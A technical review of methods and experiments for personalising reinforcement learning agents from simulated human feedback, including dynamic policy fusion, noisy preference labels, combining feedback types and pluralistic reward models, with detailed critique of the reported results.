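Return to actions A and B, with task Q-values of 1.0 and 0.6, intent Q-values of 0 and 2, and a task temperature of 0.4. Set the minimum intent temperature to 1, the maximum to 10 and the threshold to 0, as Palattuparambil and colleagues did in their navigation task. The agent takes the more probable action, so it chooses the user's action, B, only if

2/T_intent > (1.0 − 0.6)/0.4 = 1

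The intent temperature therefore has to be below 2. According to the temperature rule, this requires 10/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) < 2, which means that e⁻ᵍ > 4 and g < −log 4, or about −1.39. The average intent Q-value is 1, so each choice of A lowers g by 1 and each choice of B raises it by 1. If the agent faces the same choice at every step, it behaves as follows:

| Step | g before the step | Intent temperature | Action |
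|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.00 | A (task) |
| 2 | −1 | 2.69 | A (task) |
| 3 | −2 | 1.19 | B (user) |
| 4 | −1 | 2.69 | A (task) |
| 5 | −2 | 1.19 | B (user) |

After the first step, the agent alternates between the two actions. Raising η to 2 makes it choose B at the first step, but it still alternates afterwards. In this example, the threshold affects which action comes first but not the long-run balance. It matters more in short episodes, or when the agent passes through the relevant states only once.

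Alternation works better for a checkpoint the user wants the agent to visit than for something the user wants it to avoid. Ten steps outside the unwanted lane, at +0.2 each, bring g to 2 and raise the intent temperature from 5 to 8.8. Staying out of the lane therefore weakens the agent's reason to keep avoiding it, although most people who dislike a lane presumably dislike it for the whole drive. The effect seems to have been small on the motorway, where the personalised agent spent less than half a step per drive in the unwanted lane.

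The balance also depends on the units of the user's scores. If the same user marked every drive on a scale ten times larger, the intent Q-values would be 0 and 20. The agent would then choose B at any temperature below 20, and so would always choose it, because the maximum temperature is 10. If the marks were less than half their original size, the agent would choose B only at temperatures below the minimum of 1, and so would never choose it. Palattuparambil and colleagues set the temperatures and the threshold by trial and error, so these settings largely determine the balance, as a weight does in multi-objective learning.

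The running total measures only what the user has received. The task temperature stays fixed, and the rule does not adjust if the agent falls behind on its task. If the user's predicted rewards are wrong, or the agent cannot reach the wanted region, g can stay low and keep the intent policy at full strength while the agent runs out of time.

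## Experiments with one simulated user

Palattuparambil and colleagues tested dynamic fusion on three tasks. In 2D Navigation, the agent has 20 steps to reach a target and scores 1 if it arrives, so its average score is its success rate. In the motorway task, the score mainly rewards speed. In Pong, a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and a game that reaches the 1,000-step limit scores 0.5. The results are averages over ten random seeds, with 300 episodes per seed in navigation and 20 in the other two tasks.

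The table shows the results with preference feedback. The "task only" agent follows the task policy and the "user only" agent follows the intent policy. The weighted-sum agent learned from the task reward and the user's reward in equal parts. Static fusion combines the two policies at a fixed temperature.

| Agent | Navigation: visits to wanted region | Navigation: score | Motorway: steps in wanted lane | Motorway: score | Pong: time in wanted region | Pong: score |
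|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.085 | 1.000 | 10.9 | 40.25 | 8.0% | 0.57 |
| User only | 6.546 | 0.006 | 31.84 | 28.45 | 90.0% | 0.00 |
| Weighted sum | 9.575 | 0.000 | 11.58 | 38.14 | 41.7% | 0.00 |
| Static fusion | 3.788 | 0.602 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Dynamic fusion | 1.459 | 1.000 | 29.91 | 39.27 | 55.6% | 0.48 |

Only dynamic fusion kept most of the task score in all three tasks while greatly increasing the time spent where the user wanted. On the motorway, it lost about one point out of 40 and spent 19 more steps in the third lane. It crashed in 6% of drives, compared with 7% for the task policy and 30% for the intent policy.

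In Pong, an agent that always let time run out would score 0.5, so the personalised agent's score of 0.48 does not show that it can still win. The task policy scored only 0.57, so a loss of skill would be hard to detect.

### More visits or enough visits

Whether dynamic fusion beat static fusion in navigation depends on what the user wants. The simulated user counts every visit to the checkpoint, so by its scoring rule static fusion's 3.788 visits are better than dynamic fusion's 1.459. Palattuparambil and colleagues treat repeated visits as a fault because they have in mind a user who wants the agent to pass the checkpoint on its way to the target. That user would prefer dynamic fusion, but would not score an episode with five visits five times as high as an episode with one.

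With mixed feedback, even the checkpoint user might prefer static fusion. Dynamic fusion averaged 0.268 visits to the wanted region per episode, so at least 73% of its episodes contained no visit. Static fusion averaged 1.116 visits and still reached the target in 89.4% of episodes. With avoidance feedback, the two methods performed almost equally. Both always reached the target, and they entered the unwanted region less than once in 150 episodes.

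Palattuparambil and colleagues set the static agent's intent temperature to 5, which they chose as the best of several values. With a threshold of 0, dynamic fusion starts each episode at the same temperature and then adjusts it. Lowering the static temperature to 1 raised the number of visits to 4.987 but cut the score to 0.284. A temperature above 5 might therefore have led to fewer visits and more arrivals, but Palattuparambil and colleagues give no figures for temperatures that high.

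The motorway and Pong experiments also did not include static fusion. They show that a fused policy can satisfy the user with little loss in task performance, but cannot show that changing the temperature during an episode helps.

### Inconsistencies in the motorway results

Palattuparambil and colleagues state that they set the threshold η to 0 in all their experiments. However, their main motorway results for dynamic fusion match those they list for η = 2 in a separate test of the threshold, to the last decimal place and for all three kinds of feedback. If the labels in the separate test were the wrong way round, time in the wanted lane would fall as the threshold rose, the opposite of what the temperature formula predicts, so the main results more probably used a threshold of 2. The car spent 25.14 steps in the wanted lane with a threshold of 0, compared with 29.91 with a threshold of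 2.

Raising the threshold also produced a steady trend only with mixed feedback, although the paper reports that it increased visits to the wanted lane and reduced visits to the unwanted one under every kind of feedback. With preference feedback, thresholds of 0, 1 and 2 gave 25.14, 24.90 and 29.91 steps in the wanted lane. With avoidance feedback, the same thresholds gave 0.28, 0.35 and 0.19 steps in the unwanted lane.

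The weighted-sum agent's weight also seems to apply to the user's reward, not to the task reward as the formula states. This does not affect the main comparison, because a weight of 0.5 treats both rewards equally. But the agent improved so much at a weight of 0.7 that the choice of 0.5 accounts for much of dynamic fusion's apparent advantage:

| Motorway result | Weighted sum, weight 0.5 | Weighted sum, weight 0.7 | Dynamic fusion, threshold 0 | Dynamic fusion, threshold 2 |
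|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference: steps in wanted lane | 11.58 | 23.74 | 25.14 | 29.91 |
| Preference: score | 38.14 | 38.42 | 40.02 | 39.27 |
| Avoidance: steps in unwanted lane | 5.80 | 2.75 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Avoidance: drives with a crash | 14% | 47% | 6% | 9% |
| Mixed: steps in wanted lane | 12.61 | 23.18 | 21.52 | 25.21 |
| Mixed: steps in unwanted lane | 12.36 | 6.13 | 0.85 | 0.27 |

In the main comparison, between a weight of 0.5 and what appears to be a threshold of 2, the gap is 18.3 steps in the preferred lane. With a weight of 0.7, the gap shrinks to 6.2 steps. If the threshold is also 0, as stated, the gap is only 1.4 steps, less than the margin of error on either figure. The claim that dynamic fusion satisfies a lane preference much better therefore depends heavily on the settings.

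The evidence for dynamic fusion's advantage is stronger with avoidance feedback. Even at a weight of 0.7, the weighted-sum agent spent almost ten times as long in the unwanted lane as dynamic fusion did at a threshold of 0, and it crashed in nearly half of its drives.

The weighted-sum agent also seems to have learned badly. If an agent maximises a weighted sum of two rewards, no other agent can beat it on both, but dynamic fusion beat the 0.5 agent on both lane time and score. The weighted-sum agent probably learned badly because it had to learn from stored trajectories, without trying anything new. The comparison is fair when new trials are impractical for the user, but it is weak evidence of how well a weighted sum would work with new trials.

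The maximum temperature also affects the result. With mixed feedback, raising it from 10 to 25 cut the time in the wanted lane from 19.21 steps to 9.53, less than with the task policy alone. Anyone applying the method to a new task would need a way to choose these settings, and trial and error would require the new trials that the method is meant to avoid.

### Varying the accuracy of advice

The simulated users in these experiments never made a mistake, but Bignold and colleagues studied mistakes with their 36 Mountain Car advisers, one for each combination of six levels of accuracy and six levels of availability. The task reward was −1 for every step until the car reached the top of the hill or the episode ended at 1,000 steps. The adviser added 1 for an action it approved of and subtracted 1 for an action it disapproved of. Bignold and colleagues reported the average number of steps the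 agent needed.

Six of the advisers had an availability of 0%, so their accuracy made no difference. The grid therefore contains 31 distinct advisers, including a silent one that shows how well the agent learns alone.

A short calculation helps to explain why performance suffered most when accuracy fell to 40%. If an adviser responds with probability q and is right with probability p, its average signal for a correct action is

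q × [p − (1 − p)] = q(2p − 1)

For an adviser that always responds, this is +0.2 at 60% accuracy and −0.2 at 40%. Between those levels, the advice changes from rewarding correct actions to punishing them. The agent cannot distinguish the adviser's reward from the task reward, so it cannot discount bad advice.

The same formula shows why rare but accurate advice is useful. An adviser that responds 20% of the time and is always right gives an average signal of +0.2, the same as one that always responds and is right 60% of the time. The first adviser never rewards a wrong action, so its signal also varies less. Bignold and colleagues found that each further increase in availability helped less than the last.

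They also report that inaccuracy mattered less when advice was more frequent. This makes sense for advisers that are right more often than wrong, because their errors average out. But below 50% accuracy, the average signal favours the wrong action, so more frequent advice should do more harm.

### What B-Pref found about wrong labels

Lee and colleagues ran a similar test for pairwise comparisons with their B-Pref benchmark. Its four tasks are making a two-legged robot walk, making a four-legged robot walk, pressing a button with a robot arm, and sweeping an object into a target with a robot arm. They used each of the six versions of SimTeacher to train agents with two learning methods, PEBBLE and PrefPPO. PrefPPO is an updated version of the method of Christiano and colleagues.

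Lee and colleagues ran each combination ten times and averaged the middle half of the results, so that a few extreme runs could not dominate. For the walking tasks, they divided the return of the agent trained on comparisons by that of an agent trained directly on the hidden reward, so a result of 1 means the two did equally well. For the arm tasks, they measured how often the agent succeeded. The walking agents learned from at most 2,000 comparisons, while the limit for the arm agents was 10,000 or 20,000.

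Both methods did fairly well with the error-free teacher, the teacher that declared ties, and the teacher that skipped poor pairs. They often did badly when the teacher chose noisily or made mistakes 10% of the time. PEBBLE outperformed PrefPPO in most cases, especially on the arm tasks, but it was still vulnerable to wrong labels.

A standard remedy for wrong labels is to soften them by training the learner to predict a 95% probability, instead of 100%, that the chosen segment is better. This helped only slightly on the two-legged robot with 500 labels and a 10% mistake rate.

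#### Why a perfect teacher was not always best

On the four-legged robot, agents did better with the teacher that declared ties, and with the one that skipped poor pairs, than with the error-free teacher. Lee and colleagues do not test why, but the loss function may explain why ties help. Suppose two segments have hidden returns of 20.1 and 20.0. The error-free teacher correctly picks the first, but the loss then pushes the reward model to predict that choice with near certainty, which exaggerates a trivial difference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, the true returns give the first segment only a 52.5% chance of being preferred. A tie sets the target at 50%, which is much closer.

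Skipping may help for another reason. It removes comparisons between two failures, so the reward model can concentrate on telling good behaviour from bad.

The experiments on choosing questions also suggest that ties are informative. On the same robot, Lee and colleagues found that uncertainty sampling, whether based on disagreement or entropy, produced better agents than choosing pairs at random. Coverage-based sampling was slower and no better than random choice. When the teacher could declare ties, uncertainty sampling produced more ties than the other methods, but its agents earned higher returns.

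These sampling results come from one robot, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the effects of such design choices vary between tasks. This agrees with Christiano and colleagues' finding that disagreement sampling sometimes made learning worse. The timing of the questions mattered less, since asking more early or late in training brought no large gain over spreading them evenly.

#### Filtering out the mistakes

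Later work suggests that random mistakes need not be so damaging. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, added a filter to PEBBLE that looks for labels the reward model finds very surprising. Their argument assumes that the model's loss on every correct label is at most some small number ρ. The model must then give each correct label a probability of at least e^(−ρ). The reversed label can therefore have a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ), so its loss is at least

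−log(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −log ρ + ρ/2

If ρ is 0.1, correct labels have a loss of at most 0.1, while reversed labels have a loss of at least 2.35. The filter keeps labels for training if their loss is below a threshold based on this formula. The threshold includes an allowance for uncertainty that shrinks as training continues. If a label's loss exceeds a second, fixed threshold, the filter reverses the label and keeps it for training too.

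The filter needs a reasonable reward model from the start, or it will discard good labels and learn from bad ones. So Cheng and colleagues train the model during PEBBLE's exploration phase to predict the temporary reward for visiting unfamiliar states. Their method outperformed earlier ones on six walking and robot-arm tasks with SimTeacher's random mistakes. B-Pref's poor results with a 10% mistake rate therefore partly reflect the learning methods available in 2021.

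The filter is less suited to noisy choices between similar segments. When the model gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred, either label has a loss of 0.69, so the filter cannot detect a wrong one. It may also remove sincere labels. Suppose a reward model has learned that a driver likes the third lane, and the driver then rejects a clip in which that lane is full of lorries. The label contradicts the model's prediction, so the filter could discard or reverse it, although it contains the detail that personalisation needs.

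### Learning from several kinds of feedback

Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of simulated feedback. Four were ratings, pairwise comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two describe situations instead of clips. The program groups similar state–action pairs into clusters, then either reports the average hidden reward in each cluster (a *description*) or compares two clusters (a *descriptive preference*).

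The tests covered ten environments: six with simulated bodies that walk, run, hop or swim, one with a robot arm and three with driving tasks. For each environment, Metz and colleagues generated five datasets from segments of up to 50 steps. They used 10,000 segments, or 10,000 clusters for the descriptive kinds of feedback. They trained each reward model once and then trained a new agent on its predictions.

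Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, although demonstrations were better for a swimming task. Descriptions were also the most robust when Metz and colleagues added noise. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts used to generate the feedback. In others, including the swimming task and a four-legged walking task, agents did considerably worse than agents trained on the hidden reward.

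The success of descriptions is less surprising because the program takes each one almost directly from the hidden reward in a particular situation, and the learner receives 10,000 of them. The learner doesn't have to work out which of 50 steps made a clip good. No person could state their reward so precisely for 10,000 situations, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be difficult to collect in practice.

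#### A more accurate reward did not guarantee a better agent

Metz and colleagues also measured how closely each learned reward followed the hidden one, and found that this was only weakly linked to the agent's performance. In the four-legged walking task, the learned rewards correlated highly with the hidden reward, but the agents were mediocre. With a simulated humanoid, agents came close to expert performance despite lower correlations.

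A reward model trained on demonstrations learns to rank expert segments above random behaviour. It can guide an agent towards expert behaviour without reproducing the size of the hidden reward at each step. Researchers therefore have to train an agent to find out whether a reward model is useful.

Moderate noise sometimes improved the agent, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise stops the reward model from concentrating on small differences between similar segments. If so, noise may help for the same reason that ties helped in B-Pref.

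They then combined the six reward models, either by averaging their predictions or by giving more weight to predictions with less uncertainty. For a running robot called HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single type of feedback. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average of the single types, and sometimes did worse. In a preliminary experiment with HalfCheetah, pairs of feedback types did better than either type alone as long as the pair did not include corrections, the weakest type. Adding more types of feedback can therefore make the result worse.

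#### Fitting one reward to all the feedback

Baur and colleagues fit a single reward to all the feedback, using the product of probabilities that Jeon and colleagues proposed. In principle, Bayes' rule gives the probability of every possible reward function after the learner has seen the feedback. Calculating it exactly would mean adding up over all possible reward functions, which is impractical. Their method, MAVRL, instead trains a neural network to approximate the answer. For each state and action, the network outputs a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ, which represents its uncertainty. Training repeats three steps:

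1. Draw a possible reward for each state and action, R = μ + σε, where ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution.
2. Calculate how probable the observed feedback would be under those rewards, using a separate formula for each kind of feedback.
3. Adjust the network to make the feedback more probable, while penalising it for moving far from its starting assumption of a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

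Demonstrations and stops depend on Q-values, so a second network estimates these. The two networks have to agree, since the reward for a step should equal the Q-value of the current action minus the discounted Q-value of the next one:

R(s, a) ≈ Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)

The designer still has to tune how strongly to enforce the starting assumption and the agreement between the networks. MAVRL trained in under five seconds on small grid worlds, compared with about 155 seconds for a standard method that approximates the same probabilities by repeated sampling.

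#### Better feedback or just more of it

Baur and colleagues tested comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops in three grid worlds and three control tasks. In their scoring, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is roughly the return of a policy trained on the hidden reward.

In the main experiment, an agent that used all four kinds of feedback also had much more of it. On the grids, it learned from 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration, or 385 items in total, while an agent that used only comparisons had 64. Baur and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every agent had the same maximum number of items, 64 in most tasks and 256 in Lunar Lander. They used an automated search to choose how to divide the items among the kinds of feedback.

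| Task | Main experiment: best single kind | Main experiment: all four | Equal budget: best single kind | Equal budget: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 84.1 (stops) | 100.0 | 61.6 (ratings) | 61.9 |
| Sparse-reward grid | 95.0 (demonstrations) | 100.0 | 70.0 (comparisons) | 52.9 |
| Trap grid | 78.3 (comparisons) | 95.3 | 74.5 (comparisons) | 46.3 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | 99.7 (demonstrations) | 97.9 | 99.8 (ratings or stops) | 99.8 |
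| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 100.0 (ratings) | 100.0 | 100.0 (all kinds) | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 93.5 | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 112.4 |

In the main experiment, combining all four kinds of feedback worked best on every grid. With an equal budget, the combination was no longer best on the sparse-reward and trap grids, and was level with ratings on the cliff grid. Some pairs did much better, with demonstrations and ratings together scoring 99.1 on the cliff grid and 88.2 on the sparse-reward grid. So different kinds of feedback can complement each other, but much of the advantage of using all four came from having more feedback.

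The grid results are also imprecise. An agent with 64 ratings scored 41.1 on the cliff grid in the main experiment but 61.6 in the equal-budget experiment, so separate tuning and chance can evidently change a result by 20 points. Equal numbers of feedback items also require unequal effort, since giving a demonstration takes a person much longer than pressing a stop button.

There is stronger evidence that fitting one reward works better than averaging several. When Baur and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of feedback and averaged them, the agent scored 54.9 on the cliff grid, 47.3 on the trap grid and 59.9 in Lunar Lander. When they used MAVRL to fit one reward to all four kinds, the scores were 100.0, 95.3 and 93.5.

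#### One unreliable source among four

Baur and colleagues also made one kind of feedback unreliable without adjusting the learner's assumptions. For comparisons, they generated labels with β = 0.01, which is little better than chance, while the learner assumed β = 5. On the cliff grid, the agent that used all four kinds of feedback still scored 90.3 with unreliable comparisons, and it scored 100 with unreliable ratings or stops.

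Unreliable demonstrations, however, reduced the score to 38.1, slightly below the 43.2 reached when all four kinds of feedback were unreliable. This is probably because the learner assumed that demonstrations were very reliable (β = 10) and treated every action in them as separate evidence. Joint inference protects against an unreliable source only if the learner does not give that source too much weight.

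An agent trained only on the almost random comparisons scored 46.9 on the cliff grid, so a score in the forties does not show that an agent learned anything from its labels. On the sparse-reward grid, most of the averages and error margins in this test are exactly what ten runs would produce if each scored 0 or 100, so a drop from 100 to 90 there probably means that one run in ten failed.

### Scoring an agent by the rule that trained it

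Simulated users are good for measuring how sensitive a learning method is to a known error. When Lee and colleagues replace the error-free teacher with one that has a 10% mistake rate, they keep the task, the hidden reward and the learning method the same. If performance drops consistently over ten runs, the mistakes are responsible. Comparing careful and careless people would isolate the cause less cleanly, because the two groups would differ in other ways.

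These experiments cannot show that real users make the same errors, because the researchers chose the error rates. In MAVRL's main experiment, the simulated user produced comparisons with the same formula that the learner used to interpret them. The tests with unreliable feedback changed the amount of noise but mostly kept the same formulas, so they don't show what would happen with a person whose choices follow a different pattern.

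The evaluation can also be circular. The motorway experiment used the same count of steps in the third lane for both the training scores and the test. Suppose the agent spends 30 steps there, 12 of them stuck behind lorries. A driver who likes the lane only when it is clear would approve of 18 steps, but the evaluation would still count all 30. The test cannot detect an error in the rule because training used the same rule.

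Some of the measurements don't depend on the simulated user. On the motorway, crashes and speed showed how badly the intent policy drove on its own. Bignold and colleagues likewise measured how quickly the car climbed the hill rather than how often the adviser approved of it. These measurements show whether an agent does its task, but not whether it satisfies the user.

B-Pref partly avoids the problem by judging agents on the hidden reward instead of on the teacher's answers. If a teacher gives too little weight to the start of each clip, an agent that learns this habit will score lower. This works only because Lee and colleagues decided in advance that the habit was an error. A real passenger might care more about how a drive ends, in which case the same answers would express a genuine preference. Researchers have no hidden reward for that passenger, so they would have to let the passenger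 ride in both the original car and the personalised one and ask which is better.

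## Experiments with many simulated users who disagree

When every label comes from one hidden reward, a learner can treat contradictory labels as mistakes. Labels from many people may also contradict each other because the people want different things. To study this, researchers simulate a population of users and give each one its own hidden reward.

### Why one shared reward model fails

Suppose half the drivers in a population prefer the first lane, half prefer the third, and none of them makes mistakes. When they compare a clip of first-lane driving with a clip of third-lane driving, each clip gets half the votes. A single Bradley–Terry model fits these labels best by giving both clips the same predicted return, so it predicts each driver's choice no better than chance, even with more labels of the same kind.

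An uneven split is no better for the minority. If 60% of drivers prefer the third lane, the best model gives the third-lane clip a 60% chance of being preferred. But an agent that maximises the learned reward stays in the third lane all the time, not 60% of it, so the other 40% of drivers always get the lane they dislike.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss from not knowing the user as a game in which an agent tries to pick the response the user prefers. Let p be the probability that a particular user prefers response A to response B, and let E be the average over all users. If the agent must choose before it knows the user, it picks the preferred response with probability at most max(E[p], 1 − E[p]). If it knows the user first, the limit is E[max(p, 1 − p)]. When half the users choose A 90% of the time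 and the other half choose it 10% of the time, these limits are 50% and 90%. When all users choose A 90% of the time, both limits are 90%, so personalisation doesn't help.

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested a single model on two invented populations. In the first, two groups compared sentences about pets. Both groups liked birds most and rabbits least, but one preferred dogs to cats and the other cats to dogs. The model correctly predicted 94.9% of all their choices but only 63.3% of those between cats and dogs, so high overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on the choices where users disagree.

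The other population had two users who compared responses written by language models. One always chose the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. The single model's accuracy was 49.84%. Poddar and colleagues had kept only the pairs on which the two users disagreed, so whichever response the single model picked was wrong for one of them. The result illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often real people disagree.

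### Inferring a code for each user

The remedy that Poddar and colleagues proposed, variational preference learning (VPL), gives the reward model a short list of numbers, z, that describes the user. Nobody observes these numbers, so the method infers them from the user's labels:

1. **Encode.** A network called the encoder reads several labelled pairs from one user and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in z.
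2. **Sample.** The program draws a value of z from this distribution.
3. **Predict.** The reward model takes z along with the state, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns its rewards into predicted labels.
4. **Adjust.** Training changes both networks to reduce the loss below.

loss = −log P(label | A, B, z) + b × KL[q(z | the user's labels), p(z)]

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second, with weight b, keeps the encoder's distribution q close to a common distribution p. In the lane example, a single number would be enough, with positive values for drivers who like the third lane and negative values for those who like the first. The model has to learn this meaning during training, so the data must show which labels came from the same person.

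The policy also takes z as an input and trains on values drawn from p(z), so it does not need retraining for a new user. The user labels a few pairs, the encoder infers z from the labels, and the policy acts on that z. Comparisons do not fix the scale of each user's reward, so Poddar and colleagues replace the reward for each state with the average probability that the user would prefer that state to others in the data. This puts every user's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

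In their control tasks, each simulated user had a favourite place. In a maze, each user had one of two goals, or one of ten in a harder version, and preferred whichever state was closer to it. In a simulated home, five users each had a random ranking of five places for a bowl, and a later test had 100 users. The encoder received between 2 and 16 labels from each user, and the researchers measured how often the agent reached the right place. In the maze, VPL did about as well as an agent told the goal, while an agent trained on the single reward model went to the wrong goal. Asking the questions that revealed most about z gave the same performance with half as many labels.

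For the users who judged responses by helpfulness or honesty, eight labels raised accuracy from 49.84% to 74.75%. With four users, each caring about one of four qualities, two to eight labels raised it from 53.48% to 61.49%. Barreto and colleagues point out, however, that these tests covered new questions only from users in the training data.

VPL can also fail through *posterior collapse*, in which the encoder gives every user nearly the same z and the reward model learns to ignore it. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes checking for this by reversing all of a user's labels, which creates an imaginary user with the opposite preferences. A working encoder then produces a mirror image of the original distribution over z, with the same spread, but if the encoder has collapsed, the distribution hardly changes.

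### Weighting shared features

Barreto and colleagues describe each user by a list of weights. A network learns a set of features φ that all users share, and each user's reward is a weighted sum of them:

r_user(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_dφ_d(x)

If the features counted steps in the third and first lanes, the driver who needs three wanted steps to make up for each unwanted one could have weights of 1 and −3. In practice the method learns the features, without anyone naming them, together with the weights of the people who supplied the training labels, so it also needs to know who gave each label. For a new user, it freezes the features and fits only that user's weights, which is a simple classification problem.

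#### More labels or more people

Barreto and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model's average loss on its training data can be from its true average loss, including the loss on users it has never met. With m users who each label n pairs, the difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(1/3m) × {g + √[g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between)]}, where g = ln(2/δ)

V_within measures how much the loss varies across one user's labels, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies between users. Extra labels from the same users reduce only the V_within term.

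With δ = 0.05, V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01 and losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.106 if 30 people label 100 pairs each. It would fall only to 0.105 if the same 30 people could label infinitely many pairs. If 3,000 people labelled one pair each, the total number of labels would be the same as in the first case, but the limit would be 0.012.

Under this formula, it is therefore best to ask as many people as possible, but the formula applies to a model chosen in advance. One label per person is clearly not enough to find that person's weights when there are several features. A version for models chosen by training adds a term that grows with the variety of models the learner can choose from. A model that distinguishes between users comes from a larger set, so if the users all agree, it may need more data than a shared model to do equally well.

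#### How much the invented users disagreed

In one set of experiments, 120 simulated users judged responses by their scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Most cared mainly about one score. Good responses tend to score well on several qualities, so even users who cared about just one agreed unanimously on 54% of the training pairs. Barreto and colleagues then tried to predict the choices of three new users. For two of them, the single model did about as well as the personalised one.

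The researchers then replaced the population with one in which each user liked one quality and disliked another, and every type of user had an exact opposite. The three new users stayed the same. The single model now did no better than chance, while the personalised model did about as well as before. The advantage of personalisation therefore depended on how much disagreement the researchers had put into the population.

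New users supplied between 10 and 90 labels. In another test with simpler features, such as the length of a response, 30 labels were enough to choose noticeably better responses from a set of 40. For one new user, the personalised model's choice beat the single model's about 66% of the time, excluding ties. On the four-user data from Poddar and colleagues, with known users, the method reached 61.61%, level with VPL.

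### Learning from labels without names

Both methods require knowing which labels came from the same person, but a company may have anonymised its data. Pooled choices alone leave much undetermined. For example, an even split between two lanes could come from two groups with opposite preferences or from people with no preference. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) studies when the shares of different types of people can be recovered from anonymous totals, and assumes that the analyst already knows which types could choose each option.

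Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, avoid estimating who is in the crowd. They look for directions in which users might disagree, then let a new user's labels show which directions matter:

1. **Describe each trajectory.** An encoder turns a whole trajectory into a vector. It learns to give two partly hidden copies of one trajectory similar vectors and a different trajectory a more distant one.
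2. **Subtract.** For each labelled pair, the program subtracts the rejected trajectory's vector from the chosen one's.
3. **Find the main directions.** Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, extracts a few directions from these differences. The program keeps each direction and its opposite.
4. **Fit the new user.** Each direction receives a weight proportional to exp(average log-probability it gives to the new user's labels). The weighted sum of the directions defines the user's reward, and a new policy trains on it.

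In the lane example, suppose the winning clip has 20 more third-lane steps than the losing clip in half the pairs and 20 fewer in the other half. The average difference is 0, so a single reward model learns no lane preference. But the differences vary widely, so PCA finds the third-lane direction, and the new user's labels show whether that user prefers more or fewer third-lane steps.

The crowd's labels matter less here than they seem to. PCA uses the product of each difference vector d with itself, and reversing a label only changes the sign of d:

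(−d)(−d)ᵀ = ddᵀ

The labels can therefore affect the directions only through the average difference, which PCA normally subtracts first and which is close to zero anyway when users are evenly divided. Since the anonymous encoder does not use labels either, the directions mostly reflect how the recorded trajectories differ. The method should work well if those differences matter to users, and badly if users care about something that hardly varies in the data.

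#### Predicting choices

Kalra and colleagues simulated one user for each objective in a task. On a three-lane motorway, one user wanted to drive fast, one wanted to keep to the right-hand lane and one wanted to avoid collisions. In MO-Reacher, each of four users wanted a robot arm to reach a different goal. Five users wanted different movements from a simulated humanoid. In a kitchen, two, three or four users each wanted a robot to do a different job, such as opening the microwave. The table shows the percentage of new comparisons that each method predicted correctly, with the standard deviation over five runs. The label counts apply to the two versions of the new method, one anonymous and one that uses the identity of the user who gave each label.

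| Task | Labels per new user | Single model | VPL | Anonymous | With identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 30 | 70.2 ± 3.3 | 66.7 ± 3.1 | 78.7 ± 4.6 | 84.9 ± 5.1 |
| MO-Reacher | 60 | 54.7 ± 0.7 | 52.0 ± 3.1 | 93.5 ± 1.4 | 93.0 ± 1.5 |
| Humanoid | 250 | 76.3 ± 1.3 | 74.9 ± 2.0 | 77.9 ± 1.0 | 88.3 ± 0.5 |
| Kitchen, 2 users | 15 | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 50.4 ± 0.8 | 90.4 ± 4.1 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
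| Kitchen, 3 users | 90 | 53.2 ± 1.6 | 51.4 ± 1.5 | 82.7 ± 3.6 | 84.1 ± 2.2 |
| Kitchen, 4 users | 180 | 55.3 ± 2.2 | 51.7 ± 2.9 | 72.2 ± 2.0 | 78.4 ± 0.6 |

The anonymous method beat the single model in every environment, but by less than two points on the humanoid. In MO-Reacher, the single model's accuracy averaged 54.7%, but it was 85.3% for one user and 24.0% for another.

VPL's poor results are partly due to its settings. Its training broke down in the humanoid and kitchen tasks when the encoder received larger sets of labels, so Kalra and colleagues had it infer the user from a single label in the humanoid task. They report that the encoder's output stopped being a valid number. They call this posterior collapse, but that is a different fault, in which the encoder's output no longer depends on the user.

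#### Training policies

As Metz and colleagues also found, a more accurate reward model did not guarantee a better policy. The next table shows the policies' average scores for the first three tasks and their success rates in the kitchen. Where Kalra and colleagues tried two training methods for VPL, the table gives the better result.

| Task | Single model | VPL | Anonymous | With identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
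| Motorway | 4.3 ± 9.1 | 8.4 ± 15.1 | 5.1 ± 20.5 | 7.7 ± 16.4 |
| MO-Reacher | 16.7 ± 2.0 | 20.4 ± 1.6 | 28.6 ± 2.0 | 31.7 ± 4.5 |
| Humanoid | −48.4 ± 171.3 | −46.2 ± 172.5 | −38.8 ± 173.9 | −10.5 ± 169.4 |
| Kitchen, 2 users | 27% ± 27 | 36% ± 4 | 33% ± 18 | 83% ± 15 |
| Kitchen, 3 users | 18% ± 14 | 13% ± 19 | 24% ± 33 | 80% ± 19 |
| Kitchen, 4 users | 0% ± 0 | 10% ± 18 | 5% ± 8 | 66% ± 23 |

The anonymous method produced clearly better policies than both older methods only in MO-Reacher. With four users in the kitchen experiment, it correctly predicted 72.2% of choices, but its policies succeeded only 5% of the time, and nearly all of those successes were at opening the microwave. Identifying the user behind each label raised the accuracy by only six percentage points but raised the success rate to 66%.

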